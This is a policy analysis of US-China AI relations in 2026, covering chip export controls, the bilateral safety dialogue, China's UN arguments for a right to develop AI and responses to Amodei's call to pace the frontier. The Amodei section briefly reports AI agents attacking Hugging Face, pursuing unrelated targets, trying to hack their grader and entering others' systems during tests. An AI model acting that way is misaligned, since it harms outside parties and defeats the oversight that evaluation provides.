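On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry gave no date and referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Testing was more ambitious than anything in the September announcements.

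Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The official Chinese account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or any rules for the incident channel.

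The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Beijing sees the agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase could exclude many uses of drones and automated defences. Xinhua reported Xi's general remark about human control but did not mention a military commitment.

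It is unclear whether the two governments held a separate round of the dialogue in November. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, said only that they had scheduled the next round for that month. If officials had met by then, they had published nothing about the results. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether the controls kept the talks thin

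| Meeting | Chip policy at the time | Result on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | controls of 2022 and 2023 in force | exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | tightened 16 days later | human control of nuclear weapons decisions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | US had been approving more sales | agreement to restart talks |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | most advanced chips still barred | dialogue and incident channel |
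| Shenzhen, November 2026 | tightened the same week | human role in military decisions, according to Bessent |

The record contradicts the claim that export controls prevent the two governments from talking about AI. In the clearest case, Washington announced the rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, China's ministries denounced it the next day, and Xi discussed AI safety with Trump on 19 November. Beijing had an ideal opportunity to retaliate for the controls by refusing safety talks, and did not take it. Similarly, during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while the United States severely restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union.

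It is much harder to tell whether the talks would have achieved more without the controls. In two and a half years they have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a second statement on military decisions for which the main evidence so far is Bessent's word, and a hotline that lacked basic rules when the governments announced it. A critic of the controls can point out that the official dialogue lapsed while Washington was tightening its policy and resumed after it had begun to approve more chip sales, as one would expect if the controls affected the talks.

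But the United States also changed presidents during the gap, and the two countries fought over tariffs. Mythos Preview appeared a month before the Beijing summit and gave both governments a new reason to talk. With so few meetings and so many other causes, the timing can't establish which one was responsible.

American domestic policy, apart from chip controls, partly explains why the talks have had little substance. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance leaves him little to offer China in exchange for restricting its own developers. Abiri considers the incident channel a good first step but notes that it is used only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but writes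 that an idea that has become US policy stands in the way.

China's Foreign Ministry rejected American executives' calls to slow down in the same week that Bessent prepared to meet He. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite mistrust and American accusations of AI theft. Those accusations concern distillation, so they would probably have continued even if Nvidia had been free to sell China everything it made.

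The controls probably harm technical cooperation most. Leaders can agree on principles without exchanging files, but engineers who test an unreleased model together may need an export licence. This could explain why the talks have produced principles and a hotline but no joint testing. Secrecy between rivals would also prevent joint testing, though, and the United States and China were rivals before the controls began in October 2022.

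### The argument from leverage

Bessent believes that Beijing agreed to talks because the United States leads in AI, and concludes that Washington has to keep its lead. Anthropic takes a similar view in *2028*. If they are right, the controls make joint risk reduction more likely, rather than less likely as Xiao contends.

The history of the talks fits poorly with the idea that a bigger American lead brings more cooperation. The lead was much larger in 2024 than in 2026, so the Geneva talks should have achieved more than the Washington talks did two years later. The growing power of the models seems a better explanation for China's interest. Bessent could reply that without the controls the lead would have vanished and China would not have come at all, but there is no public evidence that would settle this.

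Leverage also requires an offer, and Washington has not made one publicly. Bessent described Trump's position on chips in November as a "very firm line", with the H200 the most advanced chip China could buy. He also complained of a "paucity of orders" for it, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. If Beijing doesn't much want the chips Washington is willing to sell, the offer would have to include better ones, which would reduce the US lead.

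A lead can affect bargaining without any explicit offer, because the weaker side may fear that the gap will grow. That fear also gives it a reason to race. Since 2022 China has joined safety talks while investing heavily in Huawei and its suppliers. Bessent concluded from the talks that American companies must stay ahead, partly to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using.

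### What a slowdown agreement would be worth

How much is lost without cooperation depends on what the two countries might otherwise have agreed. The most valuable agreement would be to slow down together. The formula L(1 − r)/(c − r) gives the months that American developers free for safety before China draws level. A joint slowdown brings China's pace c down to the American pace r, so the gap never closes and the time available depends only on how long the agreement lasts.

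If both countries worked at half pace for five years, American developers would free 30 months for safety and keep their whole lead. Chip controls add much less time if the United States slows to half pace alone. With a six-month lead, which is typical of the 2026 estimates, the Americans would gain 6 months for safety if China ran at full pace and 10 if the controls held it to 0.8 of full pace, so the controls would add 4 months. They would do more harm than good if they reduced the chance of the five-year agreement by more than 4/30, or about 13 percentage points.

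| China's pace under controls | Extra months from controls (6-month lead) | Fall in the chance of agreement that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 2 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.8 | 4 | 13 percentage points |

If the lead were 18 months and the Chinese pace were 0.8, the controls would add 12 months, and the fall would have to be 40 points.

Both sides can use this illustration. If the controls slow China only slightly, even a small loss of goodwill could outweigh the benefit. But if an agreement was already unlikely, the controls can't reduce its chance by much. Trump does not want new guardrails, and Beijing dismisses calls for a slowdown. Anyone who puts the chance of a five-year agreement at 3% without the controls has little reason to worry about losing it, provided the controls hold China to 0.9 or below. The calculation also assumes that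 the United States uses its lead to slow down. It has not done so, and without a slowdown nothing would offset a loss of cooperation.

Xiao and Sun ask for a working incident channel, which is much less than a joint slowdown. The channel would not give alignment research any more time, but it would be useful for preventing a malfunction from turning into a confrontation, a danger that the time-buying argument leaves out.

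### What rivals can share

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which gives even people who want the two countries to cooperate a reason for caution. The standard example is training models on human feedback. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it helped turn them into successful products. If American researchers shared a method like that with Chinese developers, they might improve safety in China but also shorten the American lead.

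*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether working together on each area of research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. Two areas did well on these criteria: verification (technical ways to check that another country is keeping an agreement about AI) and shared protocols (common procedures for safety work).

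The same questions apply to the proposals from the US–China talks. The answers below are a rough assessment and do not come from either government.

| Proposal | What a government would have to reveal | Could it make the other side's AI stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of major risks | its own judgements about danger | hardly |
| Incident reports | that a system failed, when and how | rarely, though a report may expose a weakness |
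| General procedures for testing models | how its testers work | a little |
| Detailed tests of hacking or biological skills | dangerous tasks and sometimes their solutions | yes, if developers train on them |
| Checks on compliance with an agreement | some facts about data centres and chips | little, but inspectors may learn secrets |
| New methods for making models follow instructions | the methods themselves | often |

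The safest subjects for the talks are the ones Chinese commentators have proposed most often. Sun wants each government to name the departments responsible, specify which incidents require notice, and bring officials and technical experts together regularly. Yuyuan Tantian wants a common scale of risk. None of this requires an American chip or an unreleased model, so the export controls are not a legal obstacle to these arrangements and would not explain a failure to complete them.

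Testing is a more sensitive subject, but the exchange of best practices that Bessent expected before Shenzhen could be limited to procedure: how long testers should have with a model, whether they should see a version without its safeguards, and how they can tell when it is hiding an ability. A government could share all of that and keep its test questions secret, though it would gain less from the exchange because neither side could compare results directly. A joint test on an open-weight model would avoid that problem.

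Verification reveals little about how to build AI, but inspectors who count the chips in a data centre learn what the export controls make China want to hide. A Chinese company that has rented or smuggled restricted hardware could not let an American inspector in. The controls would therefore obstruct an agreement even if the two governments got on well, unless it included an amnesty for chips already in use. Washington would find that hard to accept while its prosecutors are pursuing smugglers.

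In its list for November, the account Yuyuan Tantian also argued that China should have a full role in discussions of AI, and that more countries should have a say because the harm from unsafe models would affect them too.

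## The right to develop AI in China's UN diplomacy

At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats ask for a role in safety talks and also argue that every country has an equal right to develop AI. In its strongest form, this argument implies that denying a country the technology is wrong even if doing so would make the world safer. A critic who holds this view can accept all four premises of the time-buying argument, including that American developers will use their lead to work on alignment, and still object that Washington has no right to create that lead by denying China chips.

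### The 1986 declaration

The idea of a right to development came from poorer countries. Keba M'baye, a Senegalese jurist, proposed it in 1972, and African states wrote it into their human rights charter in 1981. In 1986, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* proclaimed it for the whole world. Under Article 1, every person and all peoples may "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" economic, social, cultural and political development. Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development".

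The declaration passed by 146 votes to one, with eight abstentions, according to *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introduction to the text by Subedi, a professor of international law. The United States cast the only vote against it, and Britain, Japan and West Germany were among those that abstained. Subedi writes that the declaration is not legally binding and does not clearly specify what states must do. Most governments have understood it to concern the social and economic development of developing countries, especially the poorest.

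The right belongs to people rather than governments, but Subedi thinks the text also lets states claim it because they have a right to set their own development policies. Chinese diplomacy relies on this reading.

### From equal rights to equal opportunities

Xi Jinping announced China's position on AI at a forum in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023, according to the *Letter dated 23 October 2023*, in which China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent the text to other governments. The United States expanded its chip controls on the first day of the forum. Chinese officials had presumably finished the text before then, but the first controls had already been in force for a year.

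In the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) wrote that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The words "social system" contradict the argument, which Amodei makes, that democracies should keep the best AI from authoritarian governments. The ministry condemned "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a standard UN term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority. The ministry did not name the United States or mention chips.

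The ministry did not cite the 1986 declaration either. Unlike the declaration, it gives the right to countries instead of people, and applies it to one technology instead of development in general. The ministry needs to justify the second change but does not. A country might benefit from AI made elsewhere, just as people in a country that builds no aircraft can still fly.

China got much wider support for a milder text. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) replaces equal rights with "equal opportunities", which countries should enjoy while respecting intellectual property. It also replaces the clause on exclusive groups with a statement of concern that actions "inconsistent with international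 law" could hinder AI's development. A government that considers its export controls lawful can accept that wording. The resolution excludes military AI and encourages the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier may refuse.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role in negotiating the resolution, which called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". He then said that a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China had won agreement on a general phrase that it could later apply to American policy, although Washington had never accepted that interpretation.

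A year later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to help the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The plan condemned nobody, and it also called for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" weakens China's case because it implies that countries may hold back sensitive technology, and Washington can reply that advanced chips are sensitive. The dispute would then be over who decides which technology is sensitive.

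Ambassador Jia Guide spoke of "digital sovereignty" in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states. He defined the term as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This right protects buyers from American pressure to avoid Chinese models, which matters to China because it has become a major supplier of AI. It does little for a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's chips, because a right to choose among products does not oblige anyone to sell them. Beijing was also restricting its own companies' choice at the time by limiting imports of those chips.

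Eleven days later in Shanghai, Xi returned to language closer to that of 2023. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reported that he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, and DW reported that he warned of "new historical injustices". The same month, China submitted a position paper to a UN body on information technology security. Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presented the paper as a reply to American attempts to weaponize AI against other countries.

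Outside government, Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, linked the right to develop to the safety debate. He told Global Times in September that AI governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He worries that safety rules written while one country leads will keep the others behind permanently.

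### Who supports China

| Text | What it contains on access | Support |
|---|---|---|
| UN declaration, 1986 | a right of persons and peoples to take part in development | 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | equal rights to develop and use AI; no exclusive groups | China's own statement, never put to a UN vote |
| UN resolution, 2024 | equal opportunities; transfers on agreed terms | over 140 sponsors and US support; no vote taken |
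| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | fewer technology barriers | issued at a conference in China, never put to a UN vote |
| Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | cooperation to make AI beneficial, safe and fair | 37 signatories by the end of July 2026 |

The 2024 resolution has the most support, but it contains the least criticism of chip controls. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means that no government objected strongly enough to stop it. Governments could accept the resolution without thinking that Nvidia should sell chips to China, as the American delegation clearly did.

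Membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization is a better measure of who will follow China's lead. Beijing proposed the organization in July 2025, on the day it published the Action Plan. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The proposal did not win formal approval that year. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

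Ten of the founders are African, 12 are Asian, and the others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that another eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. That brought the total to just under a fifth of the UN's membership. Many governments did not join but still attended the conference that followed the signing, to which 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

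Signing does not commit a country to China's view of export controls. The agreement's published aims are general and include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). A government could join for the training, or to stay on good terms with Beijing. The organisation is also outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although Jia had told the Geneva meeting ten days earlier that the UN should be the main channel.

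UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. The next day he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was asking for every nation to have a say in the rules for AI, not for access to chips. In Geneva he had called for wider access and demanded that any agreement put safety first, especially the safety of children, as 张 (2026) reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*.

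### What China supplies

China has shared models more readily than hardware, through its companies' open-weight releases. Xi has promised people from developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026). If China divided the places evenly among some 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. China has also developed MAZU, an early-warning system for natural hazards, and released a version for cities in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

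Compute is harder to give away. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that several Chinese ministries issued a plan for international cooperation in July 2026, and that one of its aims is better access to compute. However, Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so each chip it sends abroad is one that a Chinese developer goes without. Beijing can fairly blame American controls for part of that shortage, but a poor country looking for large amounts of compute will, for now, probably have to buy American.

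### Whether denial violates the right

No Chinese text lays out the whole argument, but it seems to run as follows. People have a right to development. A country now needs AI to develop. States must help remove obstacles to one another's development, and chip controls are an obstacle. Washington is therefore wrong to impose them.

The second step is more convincing for using AI than for building it. A clinic that wants help reading X-rays, or a ministry that wants to forecast harvests, needs a good model and a few chips or an internet connection, but doesn't need to train a frontier model. China is also hardly the kind of claimant most supporters of the 1986 declaration had in mind. It has poor regions and calls itself a developing country, but Xinhua puts its core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan ($175 billion) in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies.

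Under the duty to remove obstacles, refusing to sell something does not wrong a buyer in the same way as stopping others from selling it. American rules do both, because they also cover some foreign-made goods and foreign data centres. The Chinese wording about obstructing others fits those wider rules much better than a plain refusal to sell. Indonesia and Brazil, two of the countries to which Washington extended licensing in November 2026, are founding members of the Shanghai organisation. They can complain on their own behalf that a quarrel between two larger powers now affects what they may buy.

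AI chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, and a supplier may also fear that a model trained on them will help someone make a biological weapon. The 1986 declaration has no clause about dual-use goods. The UN General Assembly did call international peace and security "essential elements" of the right to development, and in Article 9 it denied that anyone may act with the aim of violating human rights. Article 9 would cover a government that wanted AI for repression, but not a well-meaning developer whose model escaped its control or was obtained by people who would misuse it.

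Governments have long restricted dual-use exports without agreeing that they were violating anyone's right to development. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1995, 42 states have policies against selling arms and sensitive dual-use goods to countries whose behaviour worries them, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. China is not a member and could object that the group is exclusive. Suppliers' acceptance of such restrictions also does not show that they are right to impose them.

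How much danger would justify a restriction depends on how much weight the right carries. Let q be the amount by which supplying the chips raises the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm the catastrophe would do, B the development that people lose if they do not get the chips, and w the extra weight that B deserves because people have a right to it. Denial is then justified only if

qH > wB.

Suppose the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the lost development. If the right adds no weight (w = 1), denial is justified once q exceeds 0.01%. If the right makes the loss count 100 times as much (w = 100), q has to exceed 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a right raises the standard of proof in an argument like this one. Only an absolute right, with w infinitely large, would make denial wrong regardless of its effect on safety.

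Beijing does not treat the right to develop AI as absolute. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called in 2023 for "equal emphasis on development and security", and the draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of technology for writing malicious code to rich and poor countries alike. Once Beijing accepts that some AI is too dangerous to export, its disagreement with Washington is about how large q is and who may judge it.

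China has a reasonable case on both points. If the controls delay Chinese developers by only months, they remove only a small part of the danger, so the q in their favour is small. Poorer countries would suffer as much from a catastrophe that began in California as from one that began in Hangzhou, yet no American rule gives them a say over the risk from California. A supporter of the time-buying argument can answer that people in those countries would also benefit if the United States used its lead to make AI safe, but that answer works only if American developers slow down.

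### The nuclear bargain

The best precedent for China's claim is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 1970 and is legally binding. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, which is close to the wording of the 1986 declaration. The treaty also concerns a dual-use technology, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

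But the right comes with conditions. Countries that give up nuclear weapons under the treaty must also let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check their nuclear material. Many of them think the nuclear powers have neglected their own promise to pursue disarmament. China has accepted for decades that the right is conditional. It joined the treaty in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, in 2004, and it has resisted India's admission to the group on the ground that India never signed the treaty.

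China has offered much less restraint in AI than it asks of others in nuclear trade. The Initiative calls on developers to keep AI under human control, governments to test systems according to risk, and major countries to be prudent with military AI. The Action Plan adds emergency responses to safety threats, ways of tracing misuse, and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries could accept one another's test results. These are sensible proposals, and the last could become important. But neither document names a kind of model that China will not train, a result that would make it stop, or an inspector it would let into a data centre.

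The draft export controls come closer to a real commitment because they would limit what Chinese companies may export, though they would not limit what China may build for itself. They correspond to the nuclear powers' promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

The United States has never offered chips in return for safety measures, and it accepts no limit on its own developers comparable to the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. A Chinese diplomat can accurately say that the United States is asking for the restraint required by the nuclear bargain without offering the access that came with it. An American can reply that China wants that access without accepting limits in return.

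A full bargain might let Chinese companies buy advanced chips for registered data centres, on condition that outsiders could check what ran there and test the strongest models before release. This would be harder to police than the nuclear bargain. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and making more of it takes large plants and a long time, whereas a company can switch the same chips from weather forecasting to training a hacking model in an afternoon. Both governments would also have to open their most valuable laboratories to a rival, or to a third party that both trusted. The new organisation in Shanghai is unlikely to fill that role while the United States stays out of it.

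## Amodei's September 2026 essay and the charge of racing

The nuclear bargain gave countries technology in return for accepting limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits on AI that China would eventually share, while the United States went on withholding chips. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Chinese officials and scholars answered within two days. Some questioned his motives or consistency. Another came close to the most damaging objection to the time-buying argument, that the United States uses its lead to race.

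### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for writing. He believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) recounted that four days before the essay appeared, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had published widely read posts warning that AI was accelerating dangerously.

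By pacing, Amodei means developing AI slowly enough that companies can align and safeguard each model and outsiders can confirm that they have. He does not mean halting training. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models can teach them a great deal, in his view, and "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

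1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
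3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and to verify that those governments comply.

Amodei combined the plan with measures against China. He wanted Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, act against smugglers and curb Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against distillation. If the United States carried out these measures well, he wrote, they would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes that passage and counts 12 mentions of China in the essay.

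According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also argued that democracies should slow down by no more than the American lead, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would take alignment risks that American companies are avoiding. He fears that even if those projects succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

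Amodei's plan in the essay is bolder than the one he described to ChinaTalk in 2025, when he imagined using about six months of a two-year lead. He would now let democracies use their whole lead, but that lead is much shorter than two years. Because he wants up to two years of extra time, most of it has to come from slowing China.

How much China would have to slow is easy to work out. Suppose that over some period American developers give up S months of progress for the sake of safety, while controls and other measures cost Chinese developers D months. If the Americans start L months ahead, the two sides finish level when

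D = S − L.

| American lead at the start | Chinese progress lost if the US gains 12 months for safety | If the US gains 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 15 months |

An extra year looks attainable. Two extra years would require measures that delay China by 15 to 20 months. Amodei wants tighter measures than today's, but they would have to work considerably better than the controls imposed since October 2022 appear to have worked.

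### What Beijing said, and when

Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry answered a question about the essay at a press conference on 14 September. He said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the remarks that ABC News and Chen quoted, Guo did not discuss chips, any of the three steps, or whether China would ever agree to slow down.

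Stan wrongly reported a statement by China's Commerce Ministry as a second official reply to the essay. According to Stan, the ministry had called the essay "further proof" that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony, and had treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The ministry made the statement on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in response to a question about an advisory of 8 September. In that advisory, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The translation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) shows that the question named the advisory, and *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) also connects the phrase about hegemony to it.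 Global Times, from which Stan took the quotation, had dated the statement to days before the essay.

The ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It said some of them had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI risks. The ministry would no doubt object to Amodei's request for a crackdown on distillation, but its statement does not address his case for slowing down.

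State media went further than either ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only appeared to be about global safety and was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The newspaper's report on the essay included comments from three Chinese specialists, who gave their own views and made more specific criticisms.

### Commercial motive

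Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had called in May for cooperation on AI safety, told Global Times that Amodei had several motives for his remarks about China, including commercial ones. Chinese open-weight models are challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers. In her view, Amodei wants to cut Chinese companies off from advanced American models and technology to protect his company's advantage.

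Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, made a broader accusation. He said technology companies have a strong short-term incentive to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, he argued, they start to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

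Anthropic had money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if all companies slow down in proportion, the leader stays in front.

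The accusation fits some parts of the plan better than others. Restrictions on Chinese developers help Anthropic even if no American company ever slows down. But a company that only wanted to hold off Chinese competitors would have no reason to let outside evaluators watch its staff at work, or to ask for limits on its own speed. The heads of its American rivals OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed with the essay by that evening, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). They would have little reason to support a plan whose main effect was to keep Anthropic ahead of them. Liu could answer that large companies would all gain from rules that keep out new ones, and their agreement is consistent with that. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier, also had a commercial interest, since faster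 development sells more chips.

Liu's claim that companies exaggerate the danger is harder to defend after the summer of 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them. Chen reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other people's systems during tests. Such admissions invite lawsuits and regulation, so publicity is an unlikely motive for making them.

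Chinese readers may also underrate how sincerely some Americans hold these views. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes telling a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei prefers democracy, expects AI to multiply national power, and therefore wants democracies to dominate it. The man could not believe that there was nothing more to it. Zhang writes that analysts in Beijing look for explanations in balance sheets and polls, and often miss the conviction behind American policy.

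A commercial motive would not show that Amodei is wrong. Chinese companies would profit if Washington lifted the chip controls, and that does not refute their objections either.

### Whether the United States spends its lead on racing

Xin Qiang, the Fudan University scholar who fears that AI rules will lock in existing advantages, told Chen that Americans worry China will catch up even faster if the United States slows down or regulates AI. As a result, he said, they focus more on containing China, and safety, governance and long-term risks "are in danger of being pushed aside".

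Xin did not apply this objection to chip controls, but it is stronger when applied to them. In the model of extra time, a country that develops AI at full pace gains no time for safety, however long its lead. Denying China compute would then produce only a lead. The objection holds even if the controls slow China and the lead lasts, because neither helps alignment unless the leading country slows its own development.

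American politicians provided evidence for the charge of racing the day after the essay appeared. President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He promised guardrails but dismissed the warnings as the work of "very negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some safety measures but said that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety, and he warned against losing the country's edge over China. Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

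Trump and Johnson both treated the lead as something to preserve. If they would treat a longer lead the same way, chip controls will never persuade them to slow down. Anthropic argued the opposite in *2028*. It blamed a close race for the pressure to cut corners, which implies that a comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. The American lead was longer in 2024 than in 2026, and there is little sign that developers used it to go slower. This doesn't settle the question, because Amodei says a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little with the models of the time, and he could say much the same of 2024.

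Critics can also point to Anthropic's own record. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Only a commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do can slow a company without anyone else's consent. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was admitting evaluators. He left the slowing to agreements among companies and governments.

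That choice is defensible, because a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. But Anthropic's nearest competitors are American, so by that reasoning a longer lead over China would not be enough to make Anthropic slow down. Anthropic would also need an agreement or a law that bound OpenAI, Google and xAI.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) says outright that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. Amodei prefers the term "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and the rest copy its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works best for the company in front and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

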